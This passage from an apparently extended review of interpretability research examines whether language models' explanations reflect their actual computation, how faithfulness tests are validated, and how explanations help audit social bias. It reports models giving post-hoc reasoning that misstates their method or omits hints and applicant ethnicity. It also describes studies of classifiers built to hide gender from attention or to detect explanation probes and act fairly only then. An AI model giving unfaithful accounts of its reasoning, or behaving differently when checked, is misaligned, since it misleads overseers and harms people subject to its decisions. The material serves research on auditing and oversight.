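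### Addition as described and as performed

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such a graph to compare how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with how it explains the calculation. They found two routes operating in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

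The school method gives the right answer, and nothing in the model's explanation would make a reader suspicious, but the graph contained no carrying step. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's report "has little to do with how it actually attained the result". That is slightly too strong, since both the explanation and the graph include adding 6 and 9, but the explanation is wrong about how the model found the tens digit. A model that had learned from textbooks how people describe addition would produce the same text.

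This is more direct evidence than a hint test, which can show that an explanation omits a cause but not what the model did instead. But it covers only one simple kind of problem, and the model explained its method after answering. The model might have used the carrying step if it had written that step out first. The internal account is also approximate, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in a substitute model built from sparse features. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

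### Concepts that a model can put into words

In the addition example, the model could not describe its own steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which the same group at Anthropic released in July 2026, studies internal representations that models can describe. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in an internal vector would affect the words the model produces at that point or later. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts to find what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, whatever the current context. For each vector, the lens returns a ranked list of words.

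For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

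The swap might change the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" may already contain some of the direction for "8". If so, swapping the answers themselves should work at the same depth in the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. In his part of the commentary invited by Anthropic, he reports that the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some of the prompts he examined. The alternative explanation therefore seems weak for Claude but may still apply to some prompts in Qwen.

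Another experiment shows, as amnesic probing did, that a model may represent something without using it. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal vectors. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so detecting it did not show whether the model was using it. The results were similar across the eight passages tested.

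A model can also use information that the lens does not show. When a model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. A count appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for one or gave the model a task that needed it. The model must have been tracking the line length in a form that the lens could not detect.

Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks depend on the directions that the lens identifies by removing the ten strongest at each position and running Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that require combining two facts, and was almost zero when the researchers removed the directions from the widest range of layers. The removal hardly affected sentiment classification or finding answers in a passage. The lens therefore seems least suited to explaining some of the oldest language understanding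 tasks, in which the model can reach its answer by other means.

Changing the model's internal states harmed its performance on school maths problems less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replaced intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. This supports the view that a chain of thought can contribute to an answer.

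The lens also has limits as an auditing tool. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single word piece, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries, and it doesn't show how the concepts it lists are related. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps had the intended effect, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring these representations would be enough to detect misbehaviour, because a well-practised behaviour might not involve them. A fact-checker's habit of answering "refuted" whenever a claim contains "never" could be one such behaviour. Nanda expects many false positives and thinks the lens will be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

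### Where a fact is and where to change it

In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested whether the layer where patching locates a fact is the best one to edit, and found that patching results did not help identify the best layer. They used a form of patching to locate facts in a model's layers, then changed the weights of one layer at a time to replace each fact with a new one. Some layers were generally better to edit than others, regardless of where patching had located the fact.

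Patching can still be useful as an explanation despite this result. It shows which states carry information during a particular run, while an edit changes the weights and can override that information at some other point. But the result undermines statements such as "the model stores this fact in layer 15", and it is a reason for caution when using an explanation to decide how to correct a model. Researchers also edit facts to create test cases for faithfulness tests, which only require that the edit works.

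Sparse features have a different weakness, since the dictionary may lack concepts that the model has. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. An explanation built from these features could therefore omit a concept that the model used, even one that determined its decision, which matters for accountability. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the Jacobian lens, but also many more unimportant ones.

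### Benchmarks and the relay problem

Until recently, researchers mostly tested each of these methods on examples of their own choosing. Two benchmarks from 2025 compared them on common tasks, and sparse features did poorly on both. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, tests whether methods can find the circuit for a task and the part of a vector that represents a given variable. The best method for finding variables was trained on examples of the variable in question, while sparse features were no better than the model's ordinary neurons. AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tests whether methods can detect a concept in a model's states and make the model write about it. Simple methods based on average vectors detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders, and an instruction in the prompt steered the model better than any of the internal methods.

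These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against internal explanation in general. The methods that did best on variables and on detecting concepts need a researcher to specify the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody has specified, which is what an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut needs, but they were less accurate on these benchmarks.

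Even a perfect score for locating a state would not show what happens there. In the bridge example, the state that restored 75% of the effect may be where the model matched "trains" with "railway line", or it may only have passed on a result computed elsewhere. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, argue that neither accuracy nor removing a part can show whether that part computes an answer or only relays it. They studied models whose modules communicate through a shared channel, and transplanted messages from one run into another. If the receiving module combines the message with information of its own, the transplant should produce a particular new answer that the researchers can predict.

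In one model, the predicted answer appeared in 97% of cases. Another model barely used its channel. Two others differed only in their training data, yet one relayed answers and the other computed them. A model's design therefore does not determine what its parts do, so researchers have to test each trained model. He and Wu report that their tests also work on an ordinary pre-trained model, at a point where one part was already known to pass information to another. To use the tests on a loan or fact-checking model, researchers would first have to find such a point.

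## Testing the faithfulness tests

A faithfulness test should give high scores to explanations that match the model's real reasons, but researchers normally don't know those reasons. If an explanation gets a poor score, it may be unfaithful or the test may be unreliable. To find out which, researchers build cases where they set the reason for an answer in advance, either by training a model to use a shortcut or by changing the facts it works from.

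### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers to rely on invented words such as "#0" and "#1". They copied examples from two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments, inserted the invented words at random positions, and let those words alone determine the label. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word determines the label.
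- The word determines the label only if another special word is also in the text.
- Two words determine the label by their order, so "#0" before "#1" means one class and the reverse means the other.

The two-word shortcuts imitate a real problem. Earlier research had found sentiment classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" is meaningful only in combination with the other words.

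The added examples made each dataset 20% larger, so the models still had to learn the ordinary task. To check that the models used the shortcut, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts that all contained it and had no other clue to the answer. Their accuracy was at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing.

A faithful highlight should therefore rank the planted words first. The researchers measured what share of the top-ranked words belonged to the shortcut, and how far down the ranking its last word appeared. If a method ranks the two words of a shortcut first and seventh, it scores 50% on the first measure and 7 on the second.

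Bastings and colleagues compared gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and LIME on BERT and a recurrent network. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had considered too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. The results could depend heavily on details of the set-up, such as whether a method explained the model's probability or the raw score behind it. They tried eight versions of integrated gradients alone, so a poor result for integrated gradients in another study may apply only to the version that study used.

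The design suits a developer who suspects a particular kind of shortcut. One of the simplest is relying on a single word, as the fact-checking model did when it answered "refuted" because of the word "never". But a planted word determines the label completely, so it is probably easier to find than a shortcut that only makes one answer a little more likely. A method that misses planted words is therefore a poor choice for finding real shortcuts, and even a method that finds them could miss subtler ones. The study also covers only shortcuts that consist of words, which excludes, for example, answering "entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their vocabulary.

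### Diagnosticity

Planted shortcuts test explanation methods. To evaluate the faithfulness tests themselves, Chan, Kong and Guanqing (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher score:

diagnosticity = P(score of u > score of v | u is more faithful than v)

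A test that assigned scores at random would get 0.5, provided that it never gave two explanations the same score.

Chan and colleagues used random word scores as the less faithful explanation in each pair. They found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other tests they compared, and needed less computation. But *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticity of only 0.394 for comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Softened versions of the two tests, which take the size of each word's score into account, reached 0.529 and 0.462.

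These low figures are hard to interpret because the design assumes that a highlight from any established method is more faithful than random scores. If a test often fails to rate the method's highlight above random scores, the test may be poor, or the highlight may be no better than random.

### Same answer, different reasons

Checking a faithfulness test on free-text explanations takes a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one. Random text can't serve as the unfaithful one, because it doesn't explain anything. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) solves this by editing two copies of a model so that they should give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy is given the false information that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no". The explanation that she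 is a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the first copy, a good test should score this explanation higher than the explanation that she is a lawyer.

In the main experiments, an edit was simply a new fact in the prompt, with an instruction to use it. The researchers also supplied the explanations, so that each would clearly state the edited fact. Besides fact-checking, they used three other tasks:

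- In the analogy task, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One copy knows Paris as the capital of France and the other only as a French city.
- In the counting task, the model says how many items in a list are, for example, fruits. One copy has learned that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, which leaves the total unchanged.
- In the multi-hop task, the model combines several facts to answer a question, and the two copies differ in one of them.

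Zaman and Srivastava evaluated seven tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. CC-SHAP appears twice in the table because it applies to both explanations written after the answer and chains of thought. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then for Gemma.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
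| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
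| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

No test scored statistically significantly above 0.50 in all eight measurements, and none scored significantly above it on the multi-hop task. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, scoring above 0.50 in all eight measurements and significantly so in five. But even at its best score, 0.609, it failed to pick out the faithful explanation in about four pairs out of ten.

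The scores near zero come from ties instead. A test succeeds only if it gives the faithful explanation a strictly higher score than the other, so a tie counts as a failure, and a test with only yes-or-no results produces many ties. The original version of early answering cuts the reasoning short and records whether the answer changes, so the explanations tie if the answer changes for both or for neither. On fact-checking with Qwen, this version scored 0.030. When Zaman and Srivastava instead measured how much the answer's probability changed, the score rose to 0.752.

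This makes the chance baseline for yes-or-no tests 0.25, not 0.50. If a coin toss decided the result for each explanation, half of the pairs would be ties. A score of 0.030 shows that a test rarely distinguishes the two explanations, but not that it rates the unfaithful one higher.

The design makes ties likely for simulatability and word insertion. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so an observer will usually predict that answer from either one. In the word insertion test, the tester inserts an adjective at random after the explanations are written, so neither is likely to mention it. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these two tests work in other settings. Mayne and colleagues, for instance, had observers predict a model's answers to new questions, where different reasons can lead to different predictions.

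### Whether the edits worked

The study is valid only if the edits changed the model's reasons. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. An edited model should have lower perplexity on the faithful explanation than on the unfaithful one. This was true of almost all pairs in fact-checking but fewer than half in the analogy task, probably because the analogy edits contradicted facts as well known as the capital of France. The analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's 0.939 on Gemma, are therefore not evidence for or against any test.

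The perplexity check is also easy to pass when the new fact is in the prompt, because a sentence that repeats the prompt is unsurprising whether or not the model used that fact to answer. Fact-checking has a further safeguard. An unedited model would say that Rihanna is a singer, so a "no" is evidence that the edit had an effect. The other three tasks lack this safeguard because their correct answer is the same with or without the edit.

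Fact-checking is thus the most trustworthy of the four tasks, but its results depend heavily on the set-up. The filler test scored 0.824 on Qwen, 0.299 on a version of Qwen trained to follow instructions, and 0.280 on Gemma. It scored 0.459 when the researchers edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, and 0.475 when Qwen wrote its own explanations.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the editing method makes little difference, because the fact-checking scores under the two methods correlate at 0.91. But this high correlation is due to the two tests that score near zero under both methods. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.4.

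Paraphrasing was steadier across these fact-checking variations, but it scored between 0.478 and 0.565, close to chance. Some results were better with larger models. On a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, paraphrasing reached 0.754 in fact-checking and 0.936 in counting, but only 0.396 in the analogy task.

All these figures come from the February 2025 preprint. In the abstract of the version published that November, Zaman and Srivastava name filler, not paraphrasing, as the best test overall. They also warn that tests with continuous scores can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

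### Three judges of the same transcripts

Hint tests have a different weakness. Somebody has to decide whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint, and Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much this decision matters. He applied three automatic judges to the same 10,276 transcripts in which open-weight models had switched to the hinted option:

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4% of the transcripts.
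- The same search, followed by a vote among three language models on the transcripts it had missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%, the figure in Young's other study of these transcripts.

The figure for the search alone is uncertain, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies a rate of about 82%.

To compare the last two judges, Young used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

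κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the hint about a professor's opinion, the search with the vote counted 97.3% of transcripts as acknowledging the hint, and Sonnet counted 53.9%. At those rates, they would agree on 53.7% of transcripts by chance. They actually agreed on 56.5%, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

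| Hint | Search with vote | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Metadata tag | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Automatic grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

For the professor's hint, the search with the vote found an acknowledgement that Sonnet did not in 883 transcripts, while the reverse happened in two. In a typical case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B, presenting the answer as its own conclusion.

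Young considers both verdicts defensible, but Sonnet's seems more useful to someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer. The model had chosen a different option without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. But Sonnet was sometimes the more lenient judge, and counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as acknowledging the metadata tag. Without human labels, nobody can tell how often either judge was wrong.

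The choice of judge also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 by the search with the vote and seventh by Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is first or second by either judge, and Seed-1.6-Flash is last by both.

Comparisons between hints are no more reliable. Young's earlier contrast between rule-breaking hints and social pressure relied on Sonnet's judgments, but according to the search with the vote, models acknowledged the professor's opinion more often than any other hint.

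### Training on one test and measuring with another

If several tests measure the same property, a model that improves on one should improve on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. They left out the hint test because of Young's findings about judges.

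They compared two kinds of test. Five are "contextual", meaning they work with the text the model reads and writes: early answering, adding mistakes, filler, paraphrasing and CC-SHAP. The sixth is "parametric", meaning it works on the knowledge stored in the model's weights. It is a version of the test by Tutek and colleagues, which removes the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time. The score is the share of steps for which this changes the answer. Early answering takes about 0.04 seconds per question, while the parametric test takes 20 minutes.

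Sun and colleagues sampled 40 chains of thought for each question and scored them with one of six faithfulness tests. They trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and evaluated the trained model with all six tests. They did this for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on science questions (OpenBookQA) and logic puzzles (LogiQA). One of the tests, CC-SHAP, was too slow to train on, so they used it only for evaluation.

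Training on a contextual test improved the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the parametric test improved contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic puzzles. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on the parametric test is the more reliable way to improve both kinds of score.

The counts don't support this conclusion well, because the logic puzzle counts leave out one training run in which four of the five contextual scores fell. With that run included, the success rate is 80% for parametric training, compared with 83% in the other direction. Parametric training does have a small advantage for improving scores on the four contextual tests other than CC-SHAP. It raised those scores in 75% of cases, while training on one of the four tests raised the score on another in 67%.

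The adding-mistakes and paraphrasing tests seem to conflict. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on the science questions. This is probably because only the paraphrasing test rewards answers that stay the same, so a model that became more sensitive to every edit would do better on adding mistakes and worse on paraphrasing.

The agreement between the other tests is also weak evidence that they measure faithfulness. The average gain was only 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training. When Sun and colleagues read the chains of thought with the largest contextual gains, they found that most of the improvement came from reasoning that fitted the answer better. Before training, for example, one model chose "a spa trip" as a good strategy for health but wrote that spas might not improve health. After training, it cited the question's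 statement that rest is healthy. The new text supports the answer better but may not describe more accurately how the model chose it. Sun and colleagues claim only that their framework shows how far the tests agree, not that the tests are valid.

### Which earlier results are affected

The choice of judge most affects single percentages from hint tests. For DeepSeek-R1, Young obtained both 74.8% and 94.8% from the same transcripts with different judges. Claims that one model or one kind of hint produces more faithful reasoning need at least two judges, unless the gap is very large. Gema and colleagues found that models disclose a cue less often when it comes from a tool. This result depends less on the judge because the same text appeared in both places, so a judge is less likely to treat the two conditions differently. The exact size of the gap remains uncertain.

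Scores from tests that alter the reasoning are also weaker evidence. When Zaman and Srivastava later defended chain of thought, they found that replacing the reasoning with dots often changed the answer, and they counted this in its favour. But their earlier experiments show that this test can favour the faithful explanation on one model and the unfaithful one on another. Gains from training, such as those of Admoni and colleagues, also need to be confirmed with a test that was not used in the training.

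Evidence that doesn't depend on a faithfulness score still holds. If a model's answer changes when a researcher replaces its reasoning or swaps one internal state for another, that change is a fact about the model, even if researchers don't agree on how to score it. Individual failures also remain valid evidence, such as the explanation that left out the inserted word "blue" and gave a false reason. In about a tenth of Young's transcripts (1,069), both the search with the vote and Sonnet classified the reasoning as not acknowledging the hint. Some of the answer changes in these transcripts may be due to chance, but the finding that models can leave out what changed their answer does not depend on one judge's definition.

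## Using explanations to find and reduce social bias

An explanation that omits the influence of race or gender can hide unequal treatment, whereas one that omits a planted hint is mainly a problem for researchers. Social bias is also a good test of the claim that interpretability makes AI more responsible, because researchers can measure bias without a faithfulness score. For example, they can change only an applicant's gender and see whether the decision changes. An explanation is needed only if it reveals the bias better than this test does.

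Here, a model's outputs are biased if its decisions depend on people's social group. Its internal representations are biased if they encode stereotypes, for example if the vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". A model can have either bias without the other. It may encode a stereotype that doesn't affect its hiring decisions, just as BERT encodes phrase boundaries that it barely uses to predict words. Removing a stereotype from its vectors may also leave its decisions unequal, if it can infer gender in another way. Only the outputs affect applicants, so they are the better measure of harm.

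### Attention trained to hide gender

An auditor might expect a biased model to highlight words such as "she" and "Mr". Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easily a developer could prevent this. They trained classifiers to read short biographies and decide whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. To make gender a useful clue, they removed nine-tenths of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

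penalty = −λ log(1 − a)

Here, a is the share of attention on gender words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if those words get no attention and 0.69λ if they get half of it. A model can avoid the penalty by ignoring gender, or by using gender in a way that its attention weights don't show.

| Model | Attention on gender words, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy without gender words |
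|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 51.4%, 1.3% | 96.3%, 96.2% | 93.8% |
| Recurrent network | 50.3%, under 0.01% | 96.4%, 96.7% | 93.3% |
| BERT (average over heads) | 13.9%, under 0.001% | 97.2%, 97.2% | 95.0% |

The models kept their accuracy, which they could not have done without using the gender words. The recurrent network could pass information about gender to neighbouring words before the attention layer. In a separate task, it still identified a person's gender correctly over 99% of the time when the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero. The model that used only word vectors could not pass information between words in this way, so it learned larger vectors for gender words, which made up for their low attention weights.

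Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 highlighted biographies from each of several versions of the recurrent network. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the manipulated attention. Three people are a very small sample, but readers are likely to miss a word that isn't highlighted. More worryingly, the students still found the manipulated highlights believable, rating them 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Attention trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to differ from the original also hid gender completely, but it scored only 1.00 because it often marked a single uninformative word.

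Testing the models' outputs would have worked better than reading these explanations. Pruthi and colleagues relied on accuracy to show that the models used gender, and an auditor could replace "Ms" with "Mr" and see whether the prediction changed.

### Classifiers that recognise the test

LIME and SHAP should be harder to deceive, because they measure how a model responds when its input changes. But they create altered inputs that often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that detect these inputs and behave well only on them:

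output = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and g(x) if it looks altered

In their experiments, f's decisions depended only on race or gender, while g used harmless features. They trained a separate classifier to tell real records from altered ones. The data were tables rather than text, and covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

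When g used one harmless feature, LIME ranked that feature as the most important for every test record in the first two datasets and for 91% of loan applicants. For one defendant, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the harmless feature took on the full 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. Race or gender no longer ranked first for 84% of defendants, all communities and 85% of loan applicants. When g used two harmless features, the figures for defendants and communities fell to 67% and 71%. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also sometimes misclassified real records as altered ones, so they agreed with the original biased classifiers on 75% to 91% of real records, compared with 100% for those built to fool LIME.

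The same trick would probably work on text, since a sentence with several missing words is easy to recognise. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. A simpler check is to compare the decisions that real people of different races receive. In the Florida data, the biased classifier labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. A disguised classifier has to stay biased on real records to do what its maker wants, so this comparison would expose it at once. But the auditor would need data on race, which are often unavailable.

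Both studies show that an auditor cannot accept an explanation that shows no bias when the developer providing it has a reason to conceal something. Because both involve deliberate deception, they don't show how often ordinary explanations hide bias.

### Tracing a stereotype through GPT-2

Explanations can also show how a bias arises. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a method that medical researchers use to separate a treatment's direct and indirect effects. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. In their analysis, changing a word corresponds to giving the drug, and a part of the language model corresponds to the aspirin.

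They gave the model the words "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word:

y = p("he") / p("she") = 3.1% / 22.4% = 0.14

After they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio was 31.5% / 2.4% = 13.1. They then defined three effects:

- The total effect is the relative change in y when the word changes, here 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.
- The direct effect is the change when the text says "man" but one part of the model keeps the state it had for "nurse".
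- The indirect effect is the change when the text still says "nurse" but that part receives the state it would have had for "man". This is a form of activation patching.

The total effect is an awkward measure of bias in this example, because a model with no stereotype about nurses (y = 1 for "nurse") would still have a total effect of about 12. It would give "he" a much higher probability than "she" after "man". Vig and colleagues' other test avoids this problem. It gives the model "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compares the probabilities of "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming", which suggests the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" should make no difference to an unbiased model. On such sentences, the total effect was 0.07 for an untrained model, 0.25 for the small version of GPT-2 and 1.05 for the largest.

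In the small version, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the most influential heads were in the middle layers. In the test with "The nurse said that", however, individual neurons had the strongest effects in the word vectors and the first layer. Where researchers find gender bias in the model therefore depends on the kind of sentence.

The total effect uses only GPT-2's outputs, so the researchers could find the bias without looking inside the model, but they had to look inside to locate it. Knowing the location may not help anyone remove the bias. In Hase and colleagues' experiments with facts, patching did not show which layer to edit.

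### Attributes that models use but do not mention

Testing outputs has a weakness of its own, which is that somebody must think of the attribute to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step. Their pipeline looks for attributes that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its written reasoning:

1. It groups the applications by similarity and shows 30 of them to a language model, which proposes attributes that might matter. This model does not see the decisions.
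2. Another language model writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. A third removes attributes whose versions differ in other ways as well.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. A statistical test checks whether decisions change in one direction more often than in the other, with a stricter threshold the more attributes there are.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If it finds the attribute cited as a reason in more than 30% of them, the pipeline drops the attribute.

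Arcuschin and colleagues applied this method to seven models, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table shows how many of the models had each hidden bias.

| The model favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Ethnic minorities | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Minority religions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Good English | 0 | 3 | 0 |
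| Formal writing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish speakers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. One of the largest was Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority loan applicants. In one case, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application identified him as Caucasian, the model described the income as suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it identified him as African American, the model described the same income as strong and approved the loan. Neither of the model's explanations gave his ethnicity as a reason.

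All the gender biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and all the ethnic biases favoured minorities. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence for this. They use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, and note that some of the hidden factors may therefore be legitimate.

Of the 52 reported effects, some of which are variants of the same bias, 17 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This is less serious than it sounds, because the intervals come from a method for two separate samples, while here both versions being compared come from the same application. The test used to find the biases accounts for this pairing, so it is the better guide.

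The pipeline also did well on biases that the researchers planted by instructing one model to favour certain applicants and either hide or admit it. It found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly dropped all 40 that the model admitted. Its weakest part is probably the judge of the reasoning, which agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples. The judge sometimes counted a characteristic as a reason for the decision when the model had only mentioned it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds and called them irrelevant, so the judge's errors may partly explain why the pipeline found few hidden biases in that model.

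The method resembles a hint test, but it uses attributes that occur in real applications instead of artificial cues such as the rearranged answer options of Turpin and colleagues. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which lacks its training in reasoning. But Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage on the loan task when they compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with its standard counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The rate at which the pipeline dropped attributes because the model cited them was 97.0% for QwQ and 97.2% for Qwen2.5, and both models had the same number of hidden biases.

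These findings can both be true because the tests count different things. A hint test counts individual answers, so it would detect a rise in acknowledgements from 5% to 25%, but the pipeline would miss it because both rates are below its 30% threshold. A hint also points to a particular answer and stands out in the prompt, whereas a name is an ordinary part of every application. One pair of models on one task is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning training makes no difference to how openly models discuss such attributes.

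The pipeline from Arcuschin and colleagues finds bias by testing a model's outputs, and it uses the model's written reasoning only to decide which biases a reader would miss. This is useful for judging whether people can rely on the reasoning, but it can be a poor guide to harm. In their hiring test, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, several times more than any hidden bias, but the pipeline left it out because the model cited it in 79% of its responses. An auditor who cares about unequal treatment should keep a list of the biases the model states as well as the hidden ones.

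The study also weakens Madsen and colleagues' argument that metrics miss biases nobody has thought of. A language model can now propose many possible biases, including some that a standard audit of race and gender would omit, such as those related to formal writing. It could still miss a rule as odd as the one about floor-buffing.

### Removing gender from word vectors and classifiers

The first attempts to repair biased representations focused on word vectors, which older systems used as their starting point. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed finding the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she" and removing it from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that such methods hide gender bias but do not remove it. Bias can remain because gender affects more than one direction. "Nurse" and "receptionist" may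 stay close to each other for other reasons, and a system that uses the vectors could still learn to treat them as one group. The internal account of bias was therefore misleading, since a vector with no component along the gender direction looked neutral. Testing the decisions of a system built on the vectors would have been a better check.

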